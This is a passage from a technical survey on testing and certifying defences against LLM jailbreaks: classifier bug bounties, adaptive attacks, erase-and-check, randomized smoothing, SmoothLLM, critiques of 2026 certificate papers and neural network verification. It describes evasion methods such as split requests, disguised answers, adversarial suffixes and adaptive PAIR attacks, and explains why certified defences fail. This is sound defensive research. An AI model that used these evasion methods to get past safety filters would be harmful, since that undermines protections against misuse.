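The team then built a version that used less compute and refused far less often, and tested it automatically. It blocked over 95% of held-out jailbreak attempts, against 14% for the model alone. The held-out attempts all targeted the same ten questions, so there were far fewer than 5,681 independent trials, the number of attempts in the set. The team chose the classifiers' thresholds to maximise detection on its jailbreak dataset. If that dataset included the held-out attempts, they were not wholly unseen, because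 the team had used them to tune the defence.

In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a system guarded by these classifiers. Nobody got past all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants had done so by the end of the seventh, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The 339 participants had spent about 3,700 hours, comparable to the effort that had failed against the prototype. Anthropic points out that an automatic grader told participants whether each answer was detailed enough, which a real attacker would have to find out in a laboratory, and that the company would normally update the classifiers as attacks came in. Both points are fair, but the second supports monitoring and doesn't show that the classifiers can withstand attacks on their own.

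Cunningham and colleagues found two further kinds of attack on the 2025 design. One splits a request into harmless-looking pieces spread across a long prompt, and the other disguises the answer so that only someone who has seen the prompt can understand it. These attacks also make the model less useful to the attacker. Two that combined both methods cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions from 74% to 49% in one case and 32% in the other. The gap between those two figures worried the researchers because it suggests that attackers could find variants that reduce accuracy less.

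The two-stage redesign described in the first section came next. Paid attackers made 569,000 queries against an early version of it without finding a universal jailbreak. Experts outside the bounty programme then found universal jailbreaks for the same version, using automated tools and considerable effort, which makes it hard to read the bounty result as evidence that none existed. Attackers made about 198,000 attempts against the final version over an estimated 1,736 hours and also found no universal jailbreak. That is about a third of the number of attempts made in the bounty programme against the version that the experts broke.

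The final version also had the lowest rate of serious vulnerabilities, with one in those 198,000 attempts, and Cunningham and colleagues call its results the strongest of all the systems they evaluated. It may well be more robust than the others, but the counts are too small to support a ranking. The early two-stage version had five vulnerabilities in its 569,000 queries. At that rate one would expect 1.7 in 198,000, and a simple Poisson calculation gives a 48% chance of seeing one or none. Even at the rate of the original 2025 design, the chance is about 12%. The final version does use much less computation, at 3.5% of the original design's.

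Willison objected in 2025 that a contest for universal jailbreaks hides partial ones, which would also reveal worrying gaps. Anthropic answers that a novice making a weapon needs reliable help with many steps. An attacker with an independent 60% chance of getting a detailed answer on each of ten steps has a 0.6% chance of getting all ten. But the steps are not independent, because a strategy that works on one question is likely to work on similar ones. Someone who already knows most of the process may also need only one answer. The universal standard suits the novice that Anthropic has in mind, but for most other kinds of harm, Willison's objection seems right.

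Tests like these measure how much work an attack takes. Britain's AI Security Institute tests safeguards for developers, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 states that it found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. The report also states that the expert time needed to find jailbreaks for biological misuse rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart. The extra protection can be limited to certain subjects. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk from the same month, the speaker described a model that took about five hours to jailbreak on biological misuse and about ten minutes on other harmful subjects.

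### What carries over to unseen attacks

Image-classifier researchers faced this problem earlier. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) built a suite of attacks that existing defences had not been trained against, and found that those defences gave little protection.

The bound that Dai and colleagues later proved, which the second section introduced, shows what would have to be true for protection to carry over. Its proof is short. Let $S(x)$ be the planned threat set and $T(x)$ a larger one, and write the classifier as $f = g \circ h$, where $h$ computes internal features and $g$ turns them into an answer. Take the worst input $x_1$ in $T(x)$ and any input $x_2$ in $S(x)$. Because $\rho$ and $\sigma$ limit how sharply the loss and the final layer respond to a change,

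$$\ell(f(x_1),y) - \ell(f(x_2),y) \le \rho\sigma\,\lVert h(x_1)-h(x_2)\rVert.$$

Both inputs lie in $T(x)$, so the distance on the right is at most the largest distance between the features of any two inputs in $T(x)$. Averaging over $x$ gives

$$L_T(f) \le L_S(f) + \rho\sigma V(h,T),$$

where the variation $V(h,T)$ is the average of that largest distance. A defence that does well on known attacks will therefore do nearly as well on new ones if the new ones barely move its internal features.

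The defender still needs the rule that limits $V(h,T)$ given $V(h,S)$. Dai and colleagues prove that one exists for certain linear feature extractors when the attacker may change an image by a limited distance. They also show that it fails when the planned set contains only the unchanged input, because the variation is then zero for every network, however far the features move under attack. A benchmark of fixed jailbreak prompts is not much better, since it measures only a few points in the space of attacks.

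Dai and colleagues also trained image classifiers to keep variation low. In one experiment, this raised accuracy under a combination of attacks, most of them not used in training, from 2.5% to 12.6%, while accuracy on unaltered images fell from 82.8% to 72.9%. They acknowledge that the bound can be loose and that nobody knows whether the required rule exists for neural networks in general. For language models, the theorem is best read as explaining what a transfer claim has to assume.

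Tests on language models suggest that defences protect against some unseen attacks, but much less well against attacks that adapt to the defence. Cunningham and colleagues tested their probe on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) whose work was not in the training data. The best probe let through about 1.4%. Holding out whole people is a stricter test than holding out individual prompts, because each attacker has habits that a classifier can learn. When the team combined the probe with a separate classifier, they chose the weights that minimised attack success on the test set, though equal weights did almost as well. The exchanges were also recorded in advance, so the attackers could not adapt to the probe. In experiments by Nasr and colleagues, all three defences that had trained on known attacks collapsed once the attacker adapted.

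Another approach, letting the model think for longer, requires no list of attacks. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) varied how much computation two early OpenAI reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, spent before answering. On tasks with a clear right answer, such as arithmetic with a hostile instruction in the prompt, more computation usually reduced the attacker's success, in many cases towards zero. The same happened when the model browsed a web page containing injected instructions. In some settings, the attacker's success rose at first, perhaps because the model needs a certain amount of computation to follow the attacker's instructions.

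Extra computation did not reliably protect the model against requests for harmful information. The automated attacker often found wording for which answering did not clearly violate the policy, and its success rate did not fall as the model thought for longer. Zaremba and colleagues compare the model to a judge, who may apply a clear law better with more time but cannot repair a vague one. This fits the second section's argument that "harmful" is too vague to serve as the property in a proof. The falling curves are also measurements on only two models, and no theorem guarantees that they continue to fall against an attack outside the study.

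### Reading a test report

Someone who has to judge a claim based on tests can work through the report in this order:

1. Match every figure to a version of the system. In Anthropic's 2025 work, the 4,720 hours of attacks belong to the prototype that refused 44% of traffic, while the 0.38% increase in refusals belongs to a later version. The paper states this openly, but a summary that quotes the two figures together describes a system that does not exist.
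2. Find out what counted as a success and who decided. Anthropic's automatic grader in the public demo refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and 10% on one question.
3. Check whether the test attacks influenced the defence, including its thresholds and weights. If they did, they were not unseen.
4. Look up what the attackers knew, what feedback they received and how long they had.
5. Count independent trials instead of prompts, calculate the upper bound, and work out the chance of at least one success over the number of attempts the system will face.
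6. Find the false-refusal rate for the same version at the same threshold, preferably on traffic like one's own.

Xu and colleagues add that a single attack success rate does not show whether an attack works again on the next run or whether it works on other models. Two attacks with the same rate may also exploit different weaknesses and need different remedies.

The most common sign of an overstated report is a near-zero attack success rate on a public benchmark, with no adaptive attacks tested. Nasr and colleagues found that defences with such results were often among the easiest to break. Other warning signs are a percentage given without the number of trials, and a claim about "jailbreaks" in general based on tests of only one subject. The most tempting mistake is to treat a failed search for attacks as proof that none exist.

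A red-teaming campaign cannot fill in the "strength" part of a guarantee, because its attempts are neither random nor independent. Random sampling and conformal calibration can:

| Part | No failures in 300 random trials | Conformal filter |
|---|---|---|
| Property | The defence stops the attack | The filter blocks the attack |
| Threat set | A random draw from the collection that supplied the test | A new attack exchangeable with the calibration attacks |
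| Attacker's knowledge | Anything, if the attacker does not use it to choose the prompt | Anything, under the same condition |
| Strength | A failure rate below 1%, with 95% confidence | A miss probability of at most $\alpha$, averaged over calibration samples |
| Trusted parts | Independent sampling, the judge of success, and an unchanged system | Exchangeability, correct labels, and an unchanged filter |

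## Certifying a defence against a bounded number of edits to the prompt

Conformal calibration's guarantee is an average over prompts chosen without regard to the filter, so it fails once an attacker rewrites a prompt to get past the filter. A guarantee can hold against such an attacker if it covers every prompt within a fixed number of edits of a given prompt.

The certified radius is the largest number or size of edits that a certificate covers. For text, it is usually a handful of tokens. The kind of edit matters as much as the number, because added tokens are fairly easy to certify against, while there is a hard limit on what can be certified for replaced tokens.

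### Why added tokens cannot hide a request

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) introduced erase-and-check, which the second section described for added endings. The general version deletes up to $d$ tokens in every way the threat set permits, not only from the end, and blocks the prompt if the safety filter flags the original or any shortened version.

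For the proof, let $P$ be a harmful request that the filter flags, and let $P'$ be $P$ with at most $d$ tokens added in permitted places. One of the permitted deletions removes exactly the added tokens and leaves $P$. The filter flags $P$, so the defence blocks $P'$.

If the filter is itself random, the defence blocks $P'$ with at least the probability that the filter flags $P$. For harmful requests drawn from a distribution $\mathcal{H}$, this gives

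$$\mathbb{E}_{P\sim\mathcal{H}}[\text{defence blocks } P'] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{P\sim\mathcal{H}}[\text{filter flags } P].$$

A developer can therefore certify the defence by running the filter on plain harmful requests, without collecting any attacks. Kumar and colleagues did this with two filters. Llama 2, a general language model that they instructed to act as a judge, flagged 92% of the 520 requests in AdvBench, a collection of harmful instructions. DistilBERT, a much smaller network that they trained for the task, flagged all 120 of its test requests. These figures are also the certified detection rates under attack. By the calculation in the third section, flagging all 120 requests is still consistent with a miss rate of up to 2.5%. That bound applies only to requests like those in AdvBench, which also supplied the training examples.

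The proof does not cover replaced tokens. Replacing a token amounts to deleting one and adding another, and erase-and-check can undo only the addition. The request is still missing a token, so the filter may no longer flag it.

The proof also treats the prompt as a sequence of tokens, but attackers submit text. If added characters merge with the end of the request into a new token, deleting whole tokens cannot restore the original request. A developer who wants the guarantee to hold for text has to delete characters instead, or define the threat set to exclude such merges.

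### The price in checks and false refusals

The cost depends on where the attacker may add tokens. For a submitted prompt of 100 tokens, the defence has to check the following versions besides the prompt itself:

| Where the attacker may add tokens | Most tokens added | Shortened versions |
|---|---|---|
| At the end | 20 | 20 |
| In one block, anywhere | 20 | 1,810 |
| Scattered anywhere | 3 | 166,750 |

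The last figure is the number of ways to delete one, two or three tokens out of 100:

$$\binom{100}{1}+\binom{100}{2}+\binom{100}{3} = 100+4{,}950+161{,}700 = 166{,}750.$$

Kumar and colleagues timed the scattered version with DistilBERT on one graphics processor. Checking a prompt took 0.32 seconds on average with up to two deletions, 4.59 seconds with up to four and 28 seconds with up to six. With the slower Llama 2 filter, they tested only up to three deletions.

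Each additional check can also block a harmless prompt. If the filter wrongly flags each version with probability $f$, and the $c$ checks are independent, the false-refusal rate is $1-(1-f)^c$. A 1% error rate per check gives a 19% false-refusal rate over the 21 checks for a 20-token ending. At the same error rate, a false refusal is practically certain over 166,751 checks. The filter could err only about once in 17 million checks to keep the overall rate at 1% over that many checks.

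In practice, the checks on a prompt are not independent, because its shortened versions resemble each other. On harmless prompts that the team generated with ChatGPT, erase-and-check, erasing up to 20 tokens from the end, gave the right verdict 97% of the time with Llama 2 and 98% with DistilBERT. The team had trained DistilBERT on shortened harmless prompts, which probably helped. But on the alarming-sounding prompts of XSTest, the false-refusal rate was 99.6%. This may be because erasing the end of a harmless prompt can make it sound harmful, as when a question about how to kill a frozen computer program loses its last few words.

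Kumar and colleagues also tried checking a random 30% of the shortened versions to save time. This caught over 90% of the prompts produced by one automated attack, in under 0.03 seconds each. However, a uniform sample includes the one version that the proof relies on only 30% of the time, so the provable detection rate falls to about 30% of the filter's. The rest of the measured success depends on the filter also flagging versions that still contain part of the attack, and a different attack might prevent that.

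### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing replaces a classifier's output on one input with a vote over its outputs on many noisy copies of that input. If random noise rarely changes the output, a small deliberate change to the input cannot change the result of the vote, because most noisy copies of the changed input could just as well have come from the original.

To make this exact, let $z$ be a noisy copy of the input $x$, and let $g(x)$ be the probability that the classifier flags such a copy. The defence flags $x$ if $g(x)$ is above one half. Suppose an attacker turns $x$ into $x'$. The defender knows $g(x)$ and the distribution of the noise but treats the classifier as a black box, so the proof considers the worst classifier $h$ that would give the same $g(x)$:

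$$\min_{0\le h\le 1} \sum_z h(z)\,p(z\mid x') \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_z h(z)\,p(z\mid x) = g(x).$$

The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result in statistics, identifies the worst classifier. That classifier flags the copies that are least likely to come from $x'$ relative to $x$, until it flags $x$ at the required rate, $g(x)$. The real classifier flags $x'$ at least as often as the worst one does.

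For images, the usual noise is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$ on every pixel value. Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, state the standard result. If the attacker moves the image by a distance of at most $\delta$, then

$$g(x') \ge \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(g(x)) - \frac{\delta}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the normal distribution. The vote cannot flip while $\delta$ is below $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(g(x))$. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and 90% of noisy copies flagged, the certified radius is 0.64. The method works for a network of any size because, unlike bounds computed from the weights, it needs only the network's answers.

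A smoothing certificate guarantees that the verdict on the original prompt stays the same under a bounded number of edits, whether or not that verdict was right. If the vote passes a harmful prompt before anyone attacks it, the certificate only proves that the vote also passes every edited version within that bound.

### Voting over masked prompts

Gaussian noise can't be added directly to words, so the token version of randomized smoothing masks some of them instead. *Certified Robustness for Large Language Models with Self-Denoising* (2023) defines the radius as the number of positions at which two prompts differ, and allows the attacker to put any word in each of those positions. The defence keeps a random selection of tokens, masks the rest, and classifies the result. It repeats this many times and takes a majority vote.

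Suppose the prompt has 100 tokens, each copy keeps 10 of them, and the attacker has replaced 3. All the kept tokens are unaltered with probability

$$\rho = \binom{97}{10}\bigg/\binom{100}{10} = \frac{90\cdot 89\cdot 88}{100\cdot 99\cdot 98} \approx 0.73.$$

In general, with $n$ tokens, $k$ kept and $r$ altered, $\rho = \binom{n-r}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$. To derive the certificate, imagine masking the original and the altered prompt at the same positions. With probability $\rho$ the mask hides every difference, the two copies are identical, and the classifier must give both the same verdict. The altered prompt can therefore lose at most the remaining share of the vote:

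$$g(x') \ge g(x) - (1-\rho).$$

The majority is safe if the right-hand side exceeds one half, which means that $g(x) > \tfrac{3}{2}-\rho$. For 10 tokens kept out of 100, this gives:

| Altered tokens | Copies without an altered token ($\rho$) | Copies the classifier must flag on the original |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | More than 60.0% |
| 3 | 72.7% | More than 77.3% |
| 6 | 52.2% | More than 97.8% |
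| 7 | 46.7% | More than 103.3% |

The last row is impossible, so nobody can certify more than six altered tokens in this setting, however good the classifier is. A better proof would not help, because a classifier could flag every copy without an altered token and pass every copy that contains one. It would flag every copy of the original prompt but only 47% of the copies of a prompt with seven altered tokens, so it would lose the vote.

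Keeping fewer tokens raises the limit but gives the classifier less text to work with. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect on Llama-3-8B with a multiple-choice exam. Although the model was trained to cope with missing words, its accuracy fell from 68.3% with 90% of the tokens to 34.2% with 10%.

A defender cannot run the classifier on all 17 trillion ways of keeping 10 tokens out of 100, so they estimate $g(x)$ from a sample. To certify six altered tokens with 99.9% confidence, the classifier would have to flag every copy in a sample of at least 307. The certificate also applies to the exact probability, which an attack may leave barely above one half, and a deployed vote over only ten copies would then be close to chance.

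The limit of six applies to a majority vote. A filter that blocks a prompt when more than 10% of copies look harmful could certify up to 19 altered tokens with the same masks, but it would also produce more false refusals. Delattre and colleagues use thresholds well below one half to certify more altered tokens. Erase-and-check uses the lowest possible threshold and blocks the prompt if even one version is flagged.

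Added tokens cause a different problem because they change the prompt's length. *Certifying Robustness Large Language Models via Discrete-Continuous Randomized Smoothing* fills the space after the request with dummy tokens, so an added ending counts as replacing them. With ordinary masking and a majority vote, each masked copy of a 100-token request with a 20-token ending could keep at most 3 of the 120 tokens. Erase-and-check covers the same ending with 21 checks, which fits the claim by Kumar and colleagues that their method gives much better certificates than smoothing for this problem.

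A chatbot also writes text instead of choosing a label, so the defender must label its answers before counting votes. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses a separate classifier to label each answer, for instance as harmful or harmless. The guarantee assumes a known limit on that classifier's error rate, which is hard to establish because "harmful" is hard to define.

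### SmoothLLM and its assumption about the attack

*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) presents SmoothLLM, a randomised defence against jailbreaks. Its certificate requires the added ending to be "$k$-unstable", meaning that every ending that differs from it in $k$ or more characters fails. The certificate for masked prompts, by contrast, holds for the worst classifier and the worst replacement.

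As noted in the second section, $k$-instability is an assumption about the attack. Taken literally, it is easy to refute, because if two endings of the same length both work and differ in at least $k$ characters, neither is $k$-unstable. Kumar and colleagues note that automated tools can produce an unlimited number of successful endings.

The November 2025 paper *Towards Realistic Guarantees* tested the assumption on Llama 2 and Vicuna, both in versions with 7 billion parameters, using 500 malicious prompts. As the second section mentioned, success declined gradually as more characters changed. For one automated attack on Llama 2, the success rate after $i$ random character changes was roughly

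$$0.292\,e^{-0.376\,i} + 0.013.$$

The paper's milder "$(k,\varepsilon)$-unstable" assumption is that the success rate of copies with at least $k$ changed characters in the ending is at most $\varepsilon$. Its worked example sets $\varepsilon$ to 5%, and the curve falls below 5% at six changes, so $k$ is 6.

In the example, a prompt has 240 characters, of which the last 100 are the attack, and SmoothLLM randomly changes 24 characters in each copy. The number $X$ of changes that land in the ending follows the hypergeometric distribution:

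$$\Pr[X=i] = \binom{100}{i}\binom{140}{24-i}\bigg/\binom{240}{24}.$$

On average 10 changes land there, and the probability of at least six is 97.8%. If we assume that every copy with fewer than six such changes is jailbroken, the probability $a$ that the attack fails on a single copy is at least

$$a \ge (1-\varepsilon)\Pr[X\ge 6] = 0.95\times 0.978 \approx 0.929.$$

With ten copies, the attack fails on at least half of them with probability

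$$\sum_{t=5}^{10}\binom{10}{t}(0.929)^t(0.071)^{10-t} \approx 99.998\%.$$

Two copies would already exceed the example's 95% target. This is suspiciously good for a defence that changes a tenth of the characters and takes a vote.

### When more votes do not help

The theorem requires $\varepsilon$ to be a limit for each ending separately, but the paper takes its value from a curve that averages over prompts. Two very different populations of attacks could produce the same 5% average.

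In one population, every attack has a 5% chance of surviving on each sufficiently altered copy, independently of the other copies. An attack then succeeds only if it survives on several copies at once, so the vote stops it 99.998% of the time, as calculated above.

In the other population, 95% of attacks always fail after six changes, and the remaining 5% survive every perturbation. The average success rate is still 5%, but the surviving attacks succeed on all ten copies. The defence therefore stops at most 95% of attacks, however many copies it uses, and its failure rate is about 2,400 times higher than the calculated 99.998% implies.

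Voting helps only when an attack's success varies by chance from one copy of the prompt to another. The fitted curve levels off at 1.3% instead of falling to zero, which could mean that a small group of prompts succeeds however the copies are altered. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* also reports a higher floor for PAIR, an attack that uses a language model to write persuasive prose. This makes sense, because a few misspelt words do not change the meaning of a paragraph.

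A tester could tell the two populations apart by running each attack on many altered copies and reporting each attack's success rate separately. This would correct the estimate for the tested attacks, but extending it to new attacks would still require assuming that they are equally fragile. The paper also assumes that the attacker does not adapt to the defence, and states that its fitted numbers may not carry over to other models.

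### The smoothing methods of 2026

Several newer methods are said to give larger radii or stronger guarantees. The papers use words such as "guaranteed" and "deterministic" in their titles and abstracts, but their theorems do not always support these words.

Cheng and colleagues call their method Certified Semantic Smoothing. It masks tokens in the user's text, leaves the system prompt and the chat format untouched, and takes a majority vote. With $p_A$ as the winning verdict's share of the vote and $p_B$ as the other's, their proof arrives at

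$$p_A - p_B > 2-2\rho.$$

For two verdicts, this is the same condition as $g(x) > \tfrac{3}{2}-\rho$, but their theorem and algorithm both use $1-2\rho$ on the right-hand side. This looks like an algebra error, and it greatly changes what can be certified. Under the condition they actually prove, a defence that keeps half or more of the tokens can certify nothing, because a single altered token appears in at least half of the copies. A defence that keeps 10% of the tokens can certify against at most six altered tokens, whatever the length of the prompt.

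The paper reports median radii of 8 tokens with 70% of tokens kept and 28 tokens with 10% kept. The 28-token radius cannot be a valid certificate, as the classifier that passes every copy with an altered token shows. If an attacker alters 28 tokens out of 100 and each copy keeps 10, about 97% of copies contain an altered token, so the vote flips even though the theorem's condition is satisfied. The 8-token radius is also larger than the method could certify at 70% kept, where even the wrong condition and 100,000 unanimous votes would give at most 7 tokens.

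The certificate depends on random sampling and holds with 99.9% confidence, so it is not the "deterministic certificate" described in the abstract. The proof compares prompts position by position and covers only replacements, although the threat model also includes insertions and deletions. Neither problem affects the measured drop in an automated attack's success rate on Llama-3-8B, from 84.2% to 1.2%. The method may well be a useful defence, but the published radii should not count as guarantees until the team has recalculated them.

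In *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026) randomly damage each copy of the prompt and then repair it, for example by correcting the spelling or paraphrasing, before the model reads it. The repair keeps answers to harmless prompts more useful. On an instruction-following test, Vicuna scored 38.1% without a defence, 36.7% with this method and 19.8% with SmoothLLM.

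Their theorem states that a vote over $N$ copies refuses a prompt with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ if the model refuses each copy with probability

$$\alpha \ge \frac{1}{2}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\varepsilon)}{2N}}.$$

With ten copies and $\varepsilon = 5\%$, $\alpha$ has to be at least 0.887. The theorem is correct, but it shows only that the vote will nearly always refuse if nearly every copy does, and it doesn't define a set of prompts for which that condition holds. The paper calls the bound tight, although the exact calculation in the second section reached 95% with $\alpha = 0.7$. It also assumes that $\alpha$ rises at least in proportion to the amount of damage, and calls the rate a Lipschitz constant. However, a Lipschitz constant limits how fast a quantity can change and cannot force it to rise.

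The "guarantee" therefore does not cover an attack that survives the damage and repair. When Lin and colleagues adapted PAIR to their defence, the attack succeeded against 22% of requests on Vicuna, 12% on Qwen2.5, 16% on GPT-3.5 and 2% on Llama 2. In the same test, erase-and-check did better on the first three models and equally well on Llama 2 (12%, 6%, 10% and 2%), but it halved Vicuna's score for following instructions.

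Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *CluCERT*, which came out in a conference's proceedings in March 2026, replace hidden words with similar ones instead of leaving gaps. They then group the resulting sentences by meaning and count votes only in the largest group. For up to $d$ replaced words, they bound the change in any verdict's share of the vote by

$$\gamma\left(1-\rho\right),$$

where $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that stands for how well the substitutes preserve the meaning. At $\gamma = 1$ this is the ordinary masking bound. A smaller $\gamma$ gives a larger radius, but it would have to be correct for replacements that nobody has tried, and the certification algorithm simply takes it as an input.

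The bound also requires the substitute to depend only on the visible words, but Wang and colleagues describe looking up synonyms of the hidden ones. If the look-up uses the attacker's word, that word can influence a copy even when the mask should hide it. A second theorem assumes that grouping increases the winning verdict's share and concludes that the radius grows, but an attacker may also be able to change which sentences form the largest group. Finally, the radius counts changes to the text after a language model has shortened it, so one edit to the original might cause several changes in the shortened version.

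On GPT-3.5, the reported mean radii were 1.58 words for the sentiment of short film reviews, 3.51 for sorting news stories and 1.16 for school mathematics. Without grouping, the step with the weakest proof, they were only slightly smaller, at 1.51, 3.38 and 1.05. These are classification and arithmetic tasks, so we can infer little from the results about jailbreaks.

The discrete-continuous method pads prompts with dummy tokens and adds Gaussian noise to the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model. Its certificate depends on both how many tokens the attacker replaces and how far the replacements' embeddings are from the originals. It can therefore reflect a defence's resistance to small changes, which a plain count of tokens cannot. It is less helpful when the attacker can choose any token, because the distances can then be large.

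### Text and images together

A harmless caption and a harmless picture can combine into a hateful meme, so a safety filter for memes has to judge text and image together. An attacker can change both. Delattre and colleagues show that proving a radius for text and another for images does not guarantee that the filter withstands changes to both at once. Suppose the filter flags 90% of noisy copies, and either attack alone can lower this by up to 30 points. The filter still flags a majority of copies under either attack alone, but the two together could lower the share to 30%.

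A simple, valid way to combine the proofs is to count both attacks against the same margin. If the filter flags 95% of copies and text edits can lower that by up to 20 percentage points, at least 75% are still flagged. The image radius is then $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(0.75) = 0.67\sigma$, instead of $1.64\sigma$ without text edits. This guarantee holds, but the true radius may be larger.

Delattre and colleagues instead calculate the exact worst case. They rank every noisy copy by how much more likely it is under the attacked input than under the original, multiplying the ratio for the text by the ratio for the image. With text alone, many copies tie, which makes the calculation awkward. The continuous noise in the image breaks the ties, so a single threshold $t$ describes the worst classifier. A one-dimensional search finds $t$, and the final step is to take the worst result over the permitted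 text edits.

Delattre and colleagues tested the method on LLaVA-Guard, a filter for images and text, using 400 memes that were hateful only when image and text were combined. The attacker could add a short ending to the text and change the image by a limited distance. The certified budgets were 3.76 for the image and 3.07 tokens for the text. Certifying only one input left the other unprotected and gave budgets of 3.99 for the image or 3.26 tokens for the text, so covering both reduced each budget by about 6%. A method that randomly dropped parts of both inputs certified none of the memes, because the filter could no longer detect the combination that made them hateful.

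| Method | What the attacker may change | What else the claim needs | Tested on | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified Semantic Smoothing | Replace tokens in the user's text | The corrected inequality | Llama-3-8B | Median radius 28 at 10% kept, where the proof allows 6 |
| Disrupt-and-rectify smoothing | No defined set | The model refuses at least 88.7% of copies (for ten copies and 95% success) | Vicuna, Llama 2, Qwen2.5, GPT-3.5 | 2% to 22% success for an adaptive attack |
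| CluCERT | Replace words in a shortened text | A correct $\gamma$, and grouping that an attacker cannot exploit | GPT-3.5 | Mean radii of 1.16 to 3.51 words |
| Text-and-image filter | Add a short ending and move the image | Sampling, with independent noise for text and image | LLaVA-Guard | 3.07 tokens and an image distance of 3.76 |

### A test for any certificate

Each of these theorems may hold for every input in the threat set, or only for attacks that behave as assumed. One way to tell is to check whether a prompt's membership in the threat set can be decided without running the model. For erase-and-check, counting the added tokens is enough. Membership in SmoothLLM's threat set depends on how the attack behaves, so it can't be decided without running the model.

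The difference matters when someone finds a prompt that gets through. If the certificate covers every input within the edit limit, a successful prompt within that limit proves that something specific has gone wrong, such as a bug in the code, an unlucky sample or a filter that failed to flag the original request. If the certificate covers only attacks that behave as assumed, the theorem still holds, and the developer learns only that this attack behaved differently.

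Erase-and-check and the vote over masked prompts both pass the test:

| Part | Erase-and-check, scattered additions | Majority vote, 10 of 100 tokens kept |
|---|---|---|
| Property | The defence blocks the prompt | The vote gives the same verdict as on the original |
| Threat set | A harmful request with up to $d$ tokens added anywhere | The original prompt with up to $r$ tokens replaced, where $r$ is at most 6 |
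| Attacker's knowledge | Everything, if the filter is deterministic | Everything except the random masks |
| Strength | At least the filter's detection rate on bare requests | Certain for the exact vote, or the chosen confidence (such as 99.9%) for a radius estimated from samples |
| Trusted parts | The code, the division into tokens, and the measured detection rate | The code, the random numbers, and masks that fully hide a token |

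## Proving bounds on the network's own computation

A verifier with access to the network's weights calculates limits on what the network can output for a whole region of inputs. Its guarantee is certain because it doesn't rely on sampling, whereas smoothing treats the classifier as a black box and draws conclusions from its votes. The deployed system also doesn't need noisy copies of the input.

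The developer chooses an input region, such as all embeddings within a small distance of a given prompt's embeddings. The verifier then computes, layer by layer, a set that contains every output the layer could produce from that region, and checks the property on the final set. If a guard model's score for "harmful" stays above the blocking threshold throughout that set, the guard flags every input in the region.

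These sets nearly always include outputs that the network could never produce. The method is still sound, because a property that holds for the whole set also holds for the real outputs, but a proof can fail only because some of the extra outputs violate the property. Most verification research is about shrinking the sets without making the calculation too slow.

### One small network, three methods

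Take a network with one input $x$, which lies between −1 and 1, and the output

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x).$$

ReLU, a common building block of neural networks, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. In this example, the network's output is the absolute value of $x$, and its true range is 0 to 1. Suppose the developer wants to prove that the output never exceeds 1.5.

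Interval bound propagation keeps only a lowest and a highest value for each quantity. It bounds each ReLU term between 0 and 1, and therefore their sum between 0 and 2, so the proof fails. The sum could reach 2 only if $x$ were both 1 and −1, but the intervals do not record that both terms depend on the same $x$.

Linear relaxation keeps that connection by enclosing each ReLU between straight lines. On this region,

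$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x) \le \frac{1+x}{2} \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{ReLU}(-x) \le \frac{1-x}{2}.$$

When we add the two bounds, $x$ cancels and the upper bound is 1, the exact maximum. For the lower bound, any line $\alpha x$ with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 never rises above $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$. Using the same slope for both terms gives the exact minimum of 0, while using a slope of 1 for $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and 0 for $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ gives a looser bound of −1.

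Branch and bound splits the region into pieces and bounds each piece separately. If we split at $x=0$, the output is $x$ on one side and $-x$ on the other, so we get the exact range of 0 to 1 without choosing any slopes. However, each undecided ReLU can double the number of pieces, so fifty of them could require $2^{50}$ pieces, or about a quadrillion.

Several tools apply these ideas to real networks. CROWN propagates linear bounds, α-CROWN also optimises the slopes of those bounds, and α,β-CROWN adds branch and bound. Marabou searches through the cases with a logic solver. α,β-CROWN won VNN-COMP, the annual competition for such tools, every year from 2021 to 2024. Most of the competition's problems involve image classifiers and controllers much smaller than a language model, so these wins are little evidence that the tools would work on chatbots.

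Attention, the operation that lets a language model's tokens exchange information, is difficult for α,β-CROWN even at a tiny scale. *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) tested α,β-CROWN's branch-and-bound search on 24 attention problems with only four tokens each, allowing up to ten minutes per problem. The search certified 12 and averaged 268 seconds per problem.

### Why attention is hard to bound

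In attention, each token has a query, a key and a value, which are lists of numbers. The network compares a token's query with the key of every token it can attend to, multiplying matching entries and adding up the products to give a score. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and the token receives the weighted average of those tokens' values.

The products are a problem because both factors are uncertain. In an ordinary layer, the network multiplies uncertain inputs by fixed weights, which is easy to bound. If a query entry $q$ and a key entry $k$ both range from −1 to 1, two planes lie above their product:

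$$qk \le 1+q-k \quad\text{and}\quad qk \le 1-q+k.$$

At $q=1$ and $k=-1$ the product is −1. The first formula gives 3 there and the second gives −1. At $q=-1$ and $k=1$ these two values are swapped. A verifier that always uses the same plane is therefore far off in part of the region, but one that keeps both planes for every product soon has too many combinations to handle.

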